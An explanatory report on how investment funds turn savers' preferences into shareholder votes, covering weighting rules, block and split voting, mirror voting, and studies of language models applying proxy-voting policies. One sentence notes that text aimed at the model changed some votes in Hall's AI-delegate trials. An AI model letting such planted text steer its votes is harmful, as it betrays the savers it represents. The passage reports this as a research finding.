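Even if a fund knew exactly what each investor wanted, it would have to turn those preferences into votes, and different methods can produce opposite results. Suppose a fund owns 1 million of a company's 10 million shares, and shareholders are voting on a proposal to publish the company's political spending. In the fund, 10% of investors hold 60% of the money, and 30% of them support the proposal. The other 90% of investors hold 40% of the money, and 70% of them support it. Within each group, everyone has invested the same amount. The owners of the other 9 million shares cast 51% of them in favour, and the proposal needs more than half of the votes to pass.

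### Weighting by money or by person

The plan for AI representatives in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* gives each investor a weight equal to their share of the fund. If investor *i* has *s*ᵢ invested and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a supporter and 0 for an opponent, the fund's support for the proposal is:

Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ / Σⱼ *s*ⱼ) × *y*ᵢ

In the example, support weighted by money is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 46%. If the fund counts each person once instead, support is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 66%, so the choice of weighting determines whether the majority is for or against the proposal.

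Weighting preferences by money invested suits questions about returns, because someone with ten times as much in the fund gains or loses ten times as much. It also gives savers about the same influence as if they had bought the shares directly, and pass-through programmes already work this way. But if the question is whether a company should stop polluting a river at some cost to its owners, it's hard to see why a saver with $500,000 should have ten times the say of one with $50,000. When the Dutch retail workers' pension fund asked its members about sustainable investing, each member had one vote.

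In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, a voting rule is "anonymous" if any two voters could swap ballots without changing the result. This is the principle behind one person, one vote. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that anonymity rules out all weighted voting, and leave open whether democratic norms like this one should apply outside politics.

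A fund could compromise by weighting investors by the square root of their holdings. Support in the example would then be about 58%. But someone with $1 million could double their weight by spreading the money over four accounts, and could quadruple it under a one-person-one-vote rule. Conitzer and colleagues call a rule "false-name-proof" if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. Weighting by money passes that test automatically. The other two rules pass only if the fund can tell which accounts belong to the same person, which is difficult when many investors hold the fund through brokers.

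For an ordinary fund, that practical advantage is probably decisive. Counting people makes more sense in a pension scheme, because the scheme knows who its members are and they often can't leave.

### Split votes and block votes

The fund could split its vote, casting 460,000 shares for the proposal and 540,000 against. With the 4.59 million votes in favour from other shareholders, the proposal gets 5.05 million and passes. Or the fund could cast a block vote, with all its shares going to the side backed by investors with most of the fund's money. The proposal then gets only 4.59 million votes and fails.

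| Weighting | Split vote | Block vote |
|---|---|---|
| By money | 5.05 million, passes | 4.59 million, fails |
| By person | 5.25 million, passes | 5.59 million, passes |

The block vote weighted by money defeats a proposal backed by the owners of most of the company's shares, whether they own them directly or through the fund. This could not happen if every fund split its votes in proportion to its savers' money, because the total would always match how savers would have voted the shares themselves.

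Splitting the vote also reduces the effect of errors in measuring investors' support. If a fund with a million shares measures support as 49% when it is really 51%, a split vote casts 20,000 shares the wrong way, while a block vote casts all of them the wrong way. Two points is a small error for a model that predicts investors' votes, so a fund that relies on predictions has a particularly good reason to split.

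The argument for block votes is that they give a fund more influence. In the example, the split vote adds only 80,000 more votes against the proposal than for it, so a fund that owns a tenth of the company affects the margin hardly more than an investor who owns 0.8%. A board may also pay more attention to a large shareholder with one clear position. Hu and colleagues cite Caleb Griffin, a legal scholar who supports dividing index funds' votes but accepts that doing so replaces a "unified voice" with "fractured power".

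Each fund therefore has a reason to vote as a block, even if split votes would represent savers as a whole better. American states have the same incentive in presidential elections, and nearly all of them give every elector to the statewide winner. If a manager votes as a block because it thinks its investors' majority deserves more influence, it reduces the influence of the minority in its own fund and of everyone whose fund splits its votes.

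Rounding predicted votes can distort any total, and it is especially risky when a fund casts all its shares as a block. Suppose a fund has three investors with equal stakes, and a model predicts that their chances of supporting a proposal are 51%, 51% and 10%. Rounding gives two votes to one in favour, so the fund casts all its shares for the proposal. But the average probability of support is only 37%, and if the three investors decide independently, the chance that at least two support the proposal is 31%. The fund would probably be voting against the majority of its investors.

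### How a menu can get every issue wrong

Letting investors choose a policy from a menu can misrepresent their views even if they all choose carefully. Suppose five investors with equal stakes pick between policies P and Q, which differ on executive pay, climate reports and director elections. Each investor picks the policy that matches their views on more of the three issues.

| Investor | Pay | Climate | Directors | Policy chosen |
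|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P | Q | P |
| 2 | P | Q | P | P |
| 3 | Q | P | P | P |
| 4 | Q | Q | Q | Q |
| 5 | Q | Q | Q | Q |

Three of the five choose P. But three of the five prefer Q's position on pay, and three of the five also prefer it on climate reports and on director elections. A fund that voted as a block would follow P and go against most of its investors on all three issues. Splitting the vote would help only a little, because the fund would cast 60% of its shares for P's position on each issue when only 40% of its investors support that position.

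This is known as Ostrogorski's paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, a Russian political scientist who complained more than a century ago that parties force voters to accept unrelated positions together. It requires people to agree with different packages on different issues, so it is unlikely if investors who agree with P on pay usually agree with it on climate and directors too. The individual shareholders Jackson and Zytnick studied differed mostly in how much they trusted management, but a good deal of the variation in their votes didn't fit that pattern.

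Hu and colleagues cite research by Montagnes, Peskowitz and Sridharan, who found that typical fund menus don't fully represent either progressive or conservative investors. A conference report from ECGI (2026), a European corporate governance research institute, describes a doubt about the fourteen results that would have changed if all of Vanguard's investors had chosen policies. Merritt Fox, a law professor at Columbia, pointed out that in eleven of them, the ESG and Egan-Jones policies produced the same vote, almost always against management, although they were written for investors with opposite politics. Fox suspected that these votes reflected the advisors' position as outsiders more than any investor's distinct preferences.

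Asking about each subject separately avoids the paradox, and so do AI representatives if their predictions are good. But counting issue by issue isn't always fairer. Investor 1 may have picked P because they care only about pay, in which case their preference for Q on directors hardly matters.

A menu of three or more policies creates another difficulty if the fund has to apply one of them to all its shares. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who rank three options:

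| Voters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same set of opinions can produce a different winner under each of three counting methods. Under the Borda count, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. If the option with the fewest first choices instead drops out and its supporters' votes move to their next choice, A wins by 12 to 11. A third method, which compares the options in pairs and ignores the narrowest majority when the majorities form a circle, picks B.

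In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Among them are that no single voter dictates the result, that the group prefers A to B if everyone does, and that the group's ranking of A and B doesn't depend on what people think of C. The theorem doesn't rule out good methods, but whoever writes the counting rule has to give up at least one of the conditions.

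Offering nearly identical options can also change which one wins. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing between two restaurants, where 52% prefer the Chinese one and 48% the Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters may split 26 to 26, and the Indian restaurant wins. Two of the policies Vanguard offers, the board-aligned policy and the fund's own, agree on almost 99% of ballot items. If Vanguard applied only the most popular policy, those two could split their supporters and lose to a policy that most investors like less. Vanguard avoids this problem by splitting its votes, because shares under either policy nearly always vote the same way.

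### Strength of preference and protection for minorities

A yes-or-no count treats someone who would barely notice the result like someone who cares about it deeply. Suppose the fund in the political-spending example is worth $1 billion. Supporters would give up 0.3% of their holdings to see the proposal pass, and opponents would give up 0.1% to stop it. Supporters hold $460 million, so together they would give up $1.38 million, while opponents, who hold $540 million, would give up $540,000. Measured by willingness to pay, the fund should vote for the proposal even though investors holding most of its money oppose it.

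Collecting yes-or-no answers from more people can't reveal how strongly they feel. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which nobody cares from one evenly divided between strong opposing views. A predicted probability of 0.51 can't distinguish them either. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough under certain assumptions, and that how long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. For a fund, the simplest remedy is to ask savers what cost they would accept.

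But once savers know that strong feelings count for more, they have a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people rating something from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so the average is 5. By reporting 0, the third person pulls the average down to 4, closer to their own view. Using the median removes this incentive, because it is 6 either way, but it also ignores how far below 6 the third person's opinion is. A fund could instead give every saver a fixed number of points to spread over the year's subjects, so that anyone who puts more on climate has less left for pay. Savers could still hold back points for close votes and let others settle the rest.

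Even a fund that knew how strongly everyone felt would have to decide whose gains matter most. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Adding up people's benefits gives a tie. Multiplying them favours the first option, because a product is smaller when the same total is split unequally. For one person from each half, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3.

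Split votes give minorities some protection. Investors with 46% of a fund's money who are outvoted within the fund on every issue still direct 46% of its votes, whereas under block voting they would direct none. But splitting doesn't protect them from the outcome, since everyone in the fund pays if the company adopts a costly policy.

A fund could require more than a simple majority before supporting anything that might reduce returns, as Hart and colleagues suggest with their 60% threshold for investor assemblies. In the example, the proposal would clear 60% if the fund counted people but fall well short if it counted money. But a high threshold protects only those who prefer things as they are. Savers who live beside the polluting factory may also be a minority, and the threshold makes it harder for them to win the fund's support.

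Conitzer and colleagues also consider letting a divided group separate, as diners do when they can't agree on a restaurant. Investors can likewise move to a fund with a different voting policy, if they can find one at a similar cost, but members of a workplace pension usually can't.

### The investors who say nothing

So far, everyone in the example has had an opinion that the fund knows. In Vanguard's programme, investors with about 4% of the eligible money have chosen a policy. Suppose that the same proportion have told the fund in the example what they want, and that they divide 46 to 54 like the fund as a whole. This settles 40,000 of its million votes. The manager and the company's board both oppose the proposal. The default, meaning what the fund does with the other 960,000 shares, decides the result:

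| Default for silent investors | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the manager's policy or the board | 4.61 million of 10 million | fails, 46.1% |
| Don't vote | 4.61 million of 9.04 million | passes, 51.0% |
| Vote "abstain", if abstentions count in the total | 4.61 million of 10 million | fails, 46.1% |
| Mirror the other shareholders | 5.10 million of 10 million | passes, 51.0% |
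| Use predictions that correctly show 46% support | 5.05 million of 10 million | passes, 50.5% |

The manager's own policy is the usual default. Savers chose the fund, and its stewardship team has at least studied the proposal. But this default leaves the manager with almost all the power that pass-through voting is supposed to give savers.

Voting with the board by default requires no research and favours whoever runs the company. Hu and colleagues note that in 2022 the SEC fined a fund manager, Toews Corporation, $150,000 for supporting every management proposal and opposing every shareholder proposal at more than 200 meetings without reviewing the proposals. A manager who cast the same votes would be in a much better position if its clients had agreed to this default after full disclosure.

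Not voting and voting "abstain" lead to opposite results in the table, though they seem equally neutral. Companies count votes in different ways. Some count only votes for and against, so an abstention has no effect. Others count every share present at the meeting, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Mergers and changes to a company's charter often need a majority of all existing shares, in which case not voting also has the effect of a vote against.

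Predicted votes are the only default that tries to reflect the silent investors' opinions. The table's row for them assumes perfect predictions, but models that know only people's demographics do little better than guessing. A simpler approach is to assume that silent investors agree with those who spoke up. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Hu and colleagues cite, the White House considered something like this in late 2025, a rule requiring index managers to copy the votes of clients who chose to vote. If the 4% who took part in the example were enthusiasts and 70% of them supported the proposal, the fund would cast 700,000 votes for it instead of 460,000.

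### Whether mirror voting is neutral

Mirror voting has attracted the most political interest. According to Hu and colleagues, the INDEX Act would require the largest funds to mirror other shareholders' votes when voting shares whose investors give no instructions. *Texas Stock Exchange Proposes Mandatory "Mirror Voting" for Uninstructed Shares* (2026) describes a plan to extend the idea to shares that people own through brokers. In *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets*, Macey (2026) argues that index funds should vote as passively as they invest and leave decisions to engaged investors who have a real point of view about the company.

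The main evidence comes from *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026), which recalculated two decades of American shareholder votes. It found that mirroring by passive funds would have changed fewer than half a percent of results, and possibly far fewer, depending on the method. Making the funds follow management or a proxy advisor would have changed many more, especially on contentious items. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy call mirroring the least disruptive and most neutral of the rules they studied, though they don't endorse any reform. The SEC's estimate that about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum without index funds comes from the paper's September version. Mirroring avoids that problem because the funds' shares are present.

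The first version, in June, had more dramatic figures. Hu and colleagues reported that mirroring would have changed only 12 of 644,954 results, and that one meeting in ten would have lacked a quorum without index funds. The method almost guaranteed the first finding because it assumed that index funds had voted in the same proportions as the meeting as a whole. If a fund already votes 55 to 45 like everyone else, copying everyone else changes nothing. The 12 exceptions came from shares that the calculation treated as abstaining, and they disappeared when Hu and colleagues required the funds to vote every share.

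The revised estimate is more believable, but half a percent isn't necessarily small. Half a percent of the June version's 645,000 items would be about 3,200 results. Most ballot items are routine, and management disagreed with ISS or Glass Lewis on only about 100,000 of them. If the changes were concentrated among those contested items, mirroring could have reversed up to 3% of them. Two of the three researchers, Partnoy and Bishop, had also favoured mirror voting in an earlier white paper, *Empirical Study of "Mirror Voting"*. It came from the International Institute of Law and Finance, where Partnoy is chief executive and Bishop is chief financial officer.

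How funds mirror other shareholders' votes also matters. In the June calculations, casting the whole block for the side the other shareholders preferred changed 132 results, eleven times as many as splitting it in proportion to their votes. The exact numbers share the June version's weakness, but the difference makes sense because a block vote puts every share in the block on one side, even when the other shareholders split 51 to 49.

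Hu and colleagues measure neutrality against actual vote results, which already included index funds' votes. A rule that reproduces those results is neutral only if the funds' influence on them was neutral. In *Mirroring the Market*, Atkinson and Macey (2026) instead call a fund's vote neutral if the result is the same as it would have been if active investors were the only shareholders. They show that a fund can fail this test when it votes its shares in the same proportions as other shareholders. In their example, an index fund owns 50 of a company's 100 shares, and only one of the other 50 shares votes, in favour. Because support among the other votes is 100%, the fund casts all its shares in favour. This creates a quorum, which the single share could not have done alone, and the proposal passes 51 to 0.

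The same thing can happen with better turnout. Suppose the company in the political-spending example holds a vote on a merger, which needs a majority of all 10 million shares. Of the 9 million shares outside the fund, 7 million vote, 4.4 million of them in favour. That is 63% of the votes cast but less than half of the 9 million, so the merger would fail if those were the only shares. If the fund copied the 63%, it would add about 629,000 votes in favour, and the merger would pass with 5.03 million. It would pass because the 63% leaves out the 2 million shares that didn't vote, which count against the merger under the majority rule.

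Atkinson and Macey want funds to adjust to the rule for each item, and sometimes to withhold their shares altogether. Hu and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard, mirroring only when enough of the other shares vote, for instance a quarter. That would deal with the one-share example but not the merger.

Shareholders might also behave differently if they knew that index funds would copy them. If index funds hold a quarter of a company's shares and mirror the other shareholders' votes, each of those votes counts a third more, so a hedge fund with 5% of the shares has the influence of one with 6.7%. Lund and Talley (2026), in *House of Mirrors*, find that scholars and politicians use the term "mirroring" for quite different rules. They use game theory to argue that mirroring distorts both the group's choice and shareholders' incentives to gather information. Hu and colleagues' recalculation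 can't capture these effects because it takes past votes as given. Past votes also don't plainly show what shareholders wanted. Barry, Pinnington and Zhao estimate that large shareholders' recorded support can differ considerably from their underlying preferences because they vote strategically.

None of these standards depends on what the fund's silent investors want. Mirroring treats them as if they agreed with the company's other shareholders, who may include its founder. If the founder owned 4 million of the 9 million other shares, the founder's vote would determine four ninths of the fund's mirrored vote. So no default is neutral in every sense. Mirroring is a reasonable choice for a fund that knows nothing about its investors' views and wants to avoid taking sides, provided the fund adjusts for how votes on each item are counted. A fund with tested predictions of its investors' views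 has less reason to mirror other shareholders.

### The preferences already inside the model

A fund that uses a language model to predict or prepare votes also relies on preferences that were combined much earlier, when the model was trained. Developers commonly train models by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better. They use these judgments to build a scoring system, called a reward model, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. When people disagree about which answer is better, the reward model still gives each answer a single score that combines their conflicting judgments.

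Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to choose deliberately how to combine preferences, instead of leaving the method to the details of the training software. They propose having a panel rank each set of answers and combining the rankings by an explicit rule. Another of their proposals is to predict how a representative sample of the population would rate each answer, then give the answer that would win their vote. This second proposal resembles a fund that polls its AI representatives.

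Halpern and colleagues survey the work that followed. In an idealised case with unlimited data, the standard training method ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, in which an answer's score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. In more realistic conditions, the method can even rank an answer above one that everyone prefers, because a single scoring formula has to fit every comparison.

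This means that strangers' preferences can affect savers' votes. When a model has little information about an investor, it may fall back on positions that the people who trained it found broadly acceptable. This could help explain why Fulay and colleagues' AI trustees drifted towards the models' default opinions. The fund can't correct for this by weighting by money or by person, because the predictions it adds up are already distorted.

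Some critics think that combining preferences is the wrong goal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. An automated voter would then follow rules that savers could accept for anyone voting their shares, even if those rules sometimes went against the majority's wishes. Separately, Conitzer and colleagues worry that developers who correct people's stated preferences for bias or confusion could abuse the corrections to remove inconvenient opinions.

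### Norway's overlapping consensus

Norway tried to find shared standards for its state fund, which invests the country's oil wealth for present and future citizens. Citizens have no individual accounts in the fund, so their views could not be weighted by how much money each had invested. In 2003 a government committee led by the law professor Hans Petter Graver proposed ethical rules for the fund. It based them on what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people with different moral outlooks can all accept for their own reasons. For example, a Lutheran and a socialist may disagree about why forced labour is wrong while both not wanting to profit from it.

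The committee looked for these principles largely in international agreements that Norway supported, on subjects such as human rights and the environment. It also treated earning good returns as a moral duty to future generations. Under rules Norway adopted in 2004, the fund can, on the advice of an independent ethics council, exclude companies that make certain weapons or contribute to serious abuses.

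This approach protects minorities better than majority voting, because the fund acts on a moral principle only when nearly everyone could accept it. For the same reason, it settles few shareholder votes. Neither 46% nor 66% support for a report on political spending is close to a consensus, so the fund would have to decide on other grounds. The committee also inferred what citizens could agree on without asking each of them, so people can dispute where the consensus ends.

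In August 2025, Norway's fund excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar over Israel's use of its bulldozers in the Palestinian territories, and the US government objected. In November, Norway's parliament suspended further ethical exclusions pending a review of the rules in 2026. Norway's government feared that the existing rules might force the fund to sell some of the world's largest technology companies. Norwegians could agree that the fund shouldn't contribute to serious abuses but disagree about which companies did so and how much of the stock market the fund should give up to avoid them.

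## How a language model turns a voting policy into votes

A fund with a voting policy has to apply it to thousands of ballot items every spring. A language model can do that cheaply, but few policies are precise enough to decide every vote. The people who set up the system fill the gaps when they word the policy, write the model's instructions, choose the model and set the rule for when a person takes over.

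### One proposal at Abbott Laboratories

In 2012, some shareholders of the drug company Abbott Laboratories proposed that its senior executives keep at least 75% of the shares they received as pay, after tax, until retirement age. *Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) uses this proposal to show how its language model turned ISS's voting policy into recommendations, and prints the model's full input.

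The system first needs both sides' arguments. The proponents pointed out that Abbott required its chief executive to own 175,000 shares, but granted the chief executive 200,000 shares and 295,000 stock options in 2010 alone. The board replied that all its officers met the ownership requirements and that about two thirds of top executives' pay already came as long-term share awards. It warned that a stricter rule might make some executives leave early to access their money.

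Next, the system looks up the rule for this kind of proposal. ISS's rule was to decide case by case, based on factors such as how many shares the executives owned and whether the company's ownership requirements were rigorous. A requirement counted as rigorous if the chief executive had to hold shares worth at least ten times base salary. That threshold reflects ISS's value judgment about how much of an executive's wealth should depend on the company, and another investor might have chosen five times or twenty. The rule also gives no weights for the factors.

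The software then combines the arguments and the rule into a prompt, the written instructions for the model. Lee and Souther told the model to act as an analyst at a proxy advisory firm, use the guidelines as its "primary analytical framework", ignore anything after March 15, 2012, and answer only "For" or "Against". These instructions contain value judgments too. The word "primary" leaves the model some room to depart from the rule, and allowing only two answers rules out abstaining.

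The prompt also omitted the share price and the chief executive's salary, so the model couldn't work out whether Abbott's requirement of 175,000 shares came to ten times salary. It would have had to recall the figures from its training or guess. Lee and Souther write that the two sides' statements contain the information ISS's policies consider, but the statements in their own example don't. On the 121 proposals of this type in their sample, the model agreed with ISS 49.6% of the time, about as often as random votes would.

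A system for real votes has to do more. Koster, Kaltenböck and Bos, in *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, describe one that their company, Proxywise AI, is developing. It searches other filings by the company holding the vote for relevant facts, and collects the evidence, with quotations, before it recommends a vote, so that an early conclusion is less likely to affect which evidence it picks. It also records the rules it applied and its reasons. If the policy is ambiguous or the information insufficient, as at Abbott, it marks the item for review. A person then confirms or changes the vote, and the system can save that decision as a precedent for similar cases.

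### Which votes reach a person

Koster and colleagues estimate that about nine in ten ballot items are straightforward and the rest need judgment. A manager with 30,000 items would therefore need people to consider 3,000 of them, most within a few months. The rule for choosing those items is another value judgment, because it determines which questions get human attention.

Software can check for an unclear policy or a missing fact, but neither shows whether a fund's investors disagree. If the fund's policy is to support every request for a climate report, the system will vote for each one without consulting anyone, because the rule clearly applies, even if investors are deeply divided. A manager who wants people to consider the most divisive questions would have to list those subjects in advance.

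Brutian and Beigi (2026), in *AI and the Fiduciary Test*, argue that experts should shape the method a system follows, because checking its finished recommendations isn't enough. Both work for Glass Lewis, which sells this kind of expertise. Their main example is a medical device company whose shareholders resisted a sale. The board sought rival bids from 21 parties, received none, and presented this as evidence that the price was fair. But the company had to show any rival bid to the original buyer, who then had four days to respond. Glass Lewis concluded that these terms favoured the original buyer and kept recommending a vote against the sale.

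Brutian and Beigi say that an AI system working only from extracted data could not have reached that conclusion, but they do not report testing one. A model that received the terms might well have noticed the problem. The example is better evidence that the review rule matters, because the papers appeared complete and the bidding process appeared normal. A rule that required human review only for gaps and ambiguities might never have sent the sale to a person.

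### How often the model agreed with ISS

Lee and Souther tested their method on 5,185 shareholder proposals at American companies from February 2009 to the end of 2021. Boards opposed 98% of them. They ran their own copy of Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024, and set it up so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. The model's answers matched ISS's 71.7% of the time when the prompt included only the proposal and the two sides' arguments, and 75.0% of the time when it also included ISS's rule.

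Lee and Souther conclude that the rules significantly improved agreement, but the two percentages cover different proposals. The second leaves out 619 proposals for which they found no ISS rule, and on those the model had agreed with ISS only 42.8% of the time. Subtracting them from the first result gives a comparison on the same 4,566 proposals:

| Agreement with ISS | Without ISS's rules | With ISS's rules |
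|---|---|---|
| Proposals ISS supported (3,668) | 89.6% | 85.3% |
| Proposals ISS opposed (898) | 18.8% | 33.3% |
| All 4,566 | 75.6% | 75.0% |

The rules made the model better at identifying the proposals ISS opposed and worse at identifying those it supported. ISS supported four fifths of the proposals, so the model's overall agreement with ISS hardly changed. Voting for every proposal would have matched ISS 80.3% of the time, more often than the model did.

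The rules still raised the model's average agreement from 54% to 59% when the two kinds of proposal are weighted equally. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. But the headline figure of 75% greatly overstates how well the model applied ISS's policy.

Vague rules were part of the difficulty. From 2013 onward, the model agreed with ISS each year on 58% to 70% of proposals that ISS's rules left to case-by-case judgment, compared with 75% to 84% where the rule was generally to vote in favour. Case-by-case rules grew from just under 15% of the ISS rules in Lee and Souther's sample in 2011 to about 45% in 2021. The share of proposals they covered rose from 7% to 27% over the same period, but it had been 21% in 2009, so much of that rise reversed an earlier fall.

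ISS also departed from its published rules. From 2010 to 2012, it opposed about 31% of the proposals that those rules required it to support without exception. It may have applied exceptions that it hadn't published. Either way, a fund that copied ISS's published policy into a prompt wouldn't have reproduced ISS's votes.

Broad principles cause a different problem. Koster and colleagues tried their system alongside the normal voting process at two institutions in 2026 and found that it could favour shareholder proposals more than expected from an institution's past votes. They often traced this to broad wording in the policy. If a policy only states a preference for transparency, a model could treat that as a reason to support almost any request for a report. Koster and colleagues correct the tendency by adding examples and comparing the system's recommendations with past votes. This method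 treats the past votes as the standard, which is reasonable only if those votes served savers well.

### Whether the model remembered the answers

Llama 3.3 came out three years after the last vote in the sample, so it might have learned from news reports how ISS or shareholders had voted. To check for this, Lee and Souther removed the names of all organisations from the proposals and statements and reran the test. Agreement with ISS was no lower, at 73.3% without the rules and 76.1% with them. ISS sells most of its recommendations privately, so they were probably not in the training data. The model could still have learned which kinds of proposal later became popular, and removing names wouldn't stop it from using that knowledge.

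Hindsight is a greater concern for another of Lee and Souther's results. Among environmental and social proposals that failed, the model's support predicted more serious environmental and social incidents at the company over the following year, while ISS's support didn't. The model could help protect savers' money if it recognised the risk from the documents alone, but its training data could have included news of the incidents. Lee and Souther report the test with names removed only for the model's agreement with ISS, not for its prediction of incidents.

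### How the model and the prompt change the votes

Lee and Souther repeated the test with Qwen3-Next, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Without ISS's rules, Llama supported 87% of the proposals and Qwen supported 8%. Both had the same documents and instructions, so the difference came from the models. Probably neither developer chose a position on shareholder proposals, but training left the two models with nearly opposite defaults.

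When Lee and Souther added the rules, Llama supported 82% of proposals and Qwen 66%. The written policy had removed most of the difference between the models. This is a strong argument for writing a detailed policy, because the fund gets the model's default on any issue the policy doesn't cover.

Whether Qwen is a weaker model than Llama depends on the measure. Lee and Souther consider it weaker because it agreed with ISS on only 66.3% of proposals even with the rules. But Qwen identified half of the proposals ISS opposed, while Llama identified a third. If supported and opposed proposals count equally, the two score about the same, 60% for Qwen and 59% for Llama.

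Changing the model's job description also changed its votes. When the prompt described Llama as a fund manager with a duty to clients, instead of an analyst at a proxy advisor, it supported 226 fewer proposals under the same rules, so at least 5% of its recommendations must have changed. At that rate, about 20 of the 398 shareholder proposals that came to a vote at Russell 3000 companies in the first half of 2026 would have received a different recommendation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *AI Might Make a Great Proxy Adviser* (2025) reported about 79% agreement for an earlier version of the study, which named ISS as the model's employer.

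Andrew Hall, the political scientist who built a personal voting delegate in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, also tried to imitate ISS. Hall gave Claude Sonnet 4 a prompt based on ISS's principles and 35 real shareholder proposals, and the model agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. The sample is small, so each proposal accounts for nearly three percentage points of the agreement rate. Hall describes the result as what the right prompt could achieve, so it is closer to a best case than an average.

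Small changes in the instructions, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed agreement. Hall concludes that ideology remains in voting when AI is used, but some of it moves into the prompt. Text aimed at the model also changed some votes in Hall's trials.

Some of this sensitivity is appropriate. "Long-term shareholder value" and "stakeholder accountability" are different goals, and a model that voted the same way under both would be ignoring its instructions. A different vote is harder to justify when the job title changes but the rules stay the same. Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4 are old models by late 2026. Newer ones may vote more consistently when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, though someone would still have to choose the goal even for a perfectly consistent model.

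Savers can't judge that choice unless they can see it. Lee's *Pilot Service*, a website that offers AI recommendations on shareholder proposals, discloses its prompt structure and model version. JPMorgan has published neither for Proxy IQ.

### Chatbots without a voting policy

Estin, Capuano and Fallati (2026), in *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, tested what chatbots recommend when they have no voting policy to follow. They chose 49 contests from 2023 to 2025 in which dissident investors opposed a company's directors or a planned deal. They asked four chatbots to advise investors as an analyst would, and repeated the prompt on three days in early 2026. The report names the chatbots but not the model versions.

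| Chatbot | Sided with the company | Sided with the dissidents | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 37% | 51% | 12% |
| Claude | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Gemini | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| Perplexity | 41% | 52% | 7% |

All four chatbots sided with the company less often than ISS or Glass Lewis, which did so in 56% and 55% of contests. Companies won 59% of the actual votes. Some answers mentioned the real outcome, although the prompt told the chatbots to use only earlier information. But hindsight should have made them side with companies more often, so it doesn't explain why they did so less often than the two advisers.

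In 38% of the contests, a chatbot changed its recommendation at least once when given the same prompt again. A fund that relied on a single answer could therefore vote differently depending on when it asked. Lee and Souther avoided this by turning off the randomness in their model's answers, which is easier for someone who runs their own copy of the model.

The chatbots also relied heavily on the firms they might replace, citing support from ISS or Glass Lewis in 71% of their recommendations for companies and 58% of those for dissidents. Press releases made up nearly a third of their sources, while leading business publications made up 6%. Estin and colleagues work for Kekst CNC, a communications firm that advises companies in these contests, so they benefit if companies believe that press releases can influence chatbots' recommendations. Forty-nine contests are too few to establish a lasting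 bias in any one product, especially as developers keep updating the models.

### Why agreement with ISS isn't agreement with savers

Perfect agreement with ISS would show only that a model can copy ISS. In Lee and Souther's sample, ISS supported 74% of shareholder proposals, while average support among the shares voted was 31%. This gap doesn't prove that ISS misjudged savers' wishes, because the managers who cast most of the votes usually hadn't asked savers what they wanted either.

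In Vanguard's programme, the most popular choice among participants in 2026, measured by assets, was to vote with the board. Boards opposed almost every proposal in Lee and Souther's sample, so a model that matched ISS perfectly would have voted against that policy about three quarters of the time.

Lee and Souther compared their model's votes with shareholders' votes. Among the proposals ISS supported, those the model also supported averaged 40.2% of the vote, and those it opposed averaged 33.9%. Much of this difference came from the kinds of proposal and company. After accounting for these and for ISS's recommendation, the model's support was associated with only 1.3 percentage points more of the vote, compared with 19.6 points for ISS's support. Lee and Souther conclude that the model captures shareholder preferences that ISS misses. If so, it captures little of them, and they are mostly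 the preferences of institutions. To find out whether a model's votes match beneficiaries' preferences, researchers would have to ask beneficiaries how they would vote on the same proposals.

The model's disagreements with ISS may be more informative. The model had no clients, so Lee and Souther used it to check whether ISS applied its own rules impartially. Of 507 proposals at companies that had disclosed hiring a governance consultant, ISS opposed and the model supported 19.9%, compared with 12.3% at other companies. The gap was still about 7 percentage points after they accounted for differences between the companies and proposals.

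Consultants may have helped companies persuade ISS, but Lee and Souther don't claim to have shown this. Companies rarely name the consultant, so nobody can tell from the filings whether ISS's consulting business was involved. Companies that hire consultants may also lobby in other ways, or give ISS relevant facts that were not in the model's input. When Lee and Souther used Glass Lewis's rules and recommendations instead, the link almost disappeared once they accounted for other differences.

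If companies do influence ISS's advice, a fund shouldn't train a model simply to reproduce ISS's past recommendations. The model would learn the effects of that influence along with the policy, and a model that matched ISS more closely would copy more of those effects.

### A model built to raise share prices

In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) gave their system the goal of choosing whichever result would do more for the company's share price, rather than a voting policy. The system votes by combining three machine-learning methods, none of them a language model, that make predictions from the type of proposal and from company data such as profits, size and governance ratings. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.2, only to sort the proposals into seven topics.

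For each proposal, the system predicts the company's abnormal return over the three days around the vote, meaning the part of the share price's movement that general market movements don't explain. It makes one prediction for the proposal passing and another for it failing. It recommends a vote in favour when:

*R*(pass) > *R*(fail)

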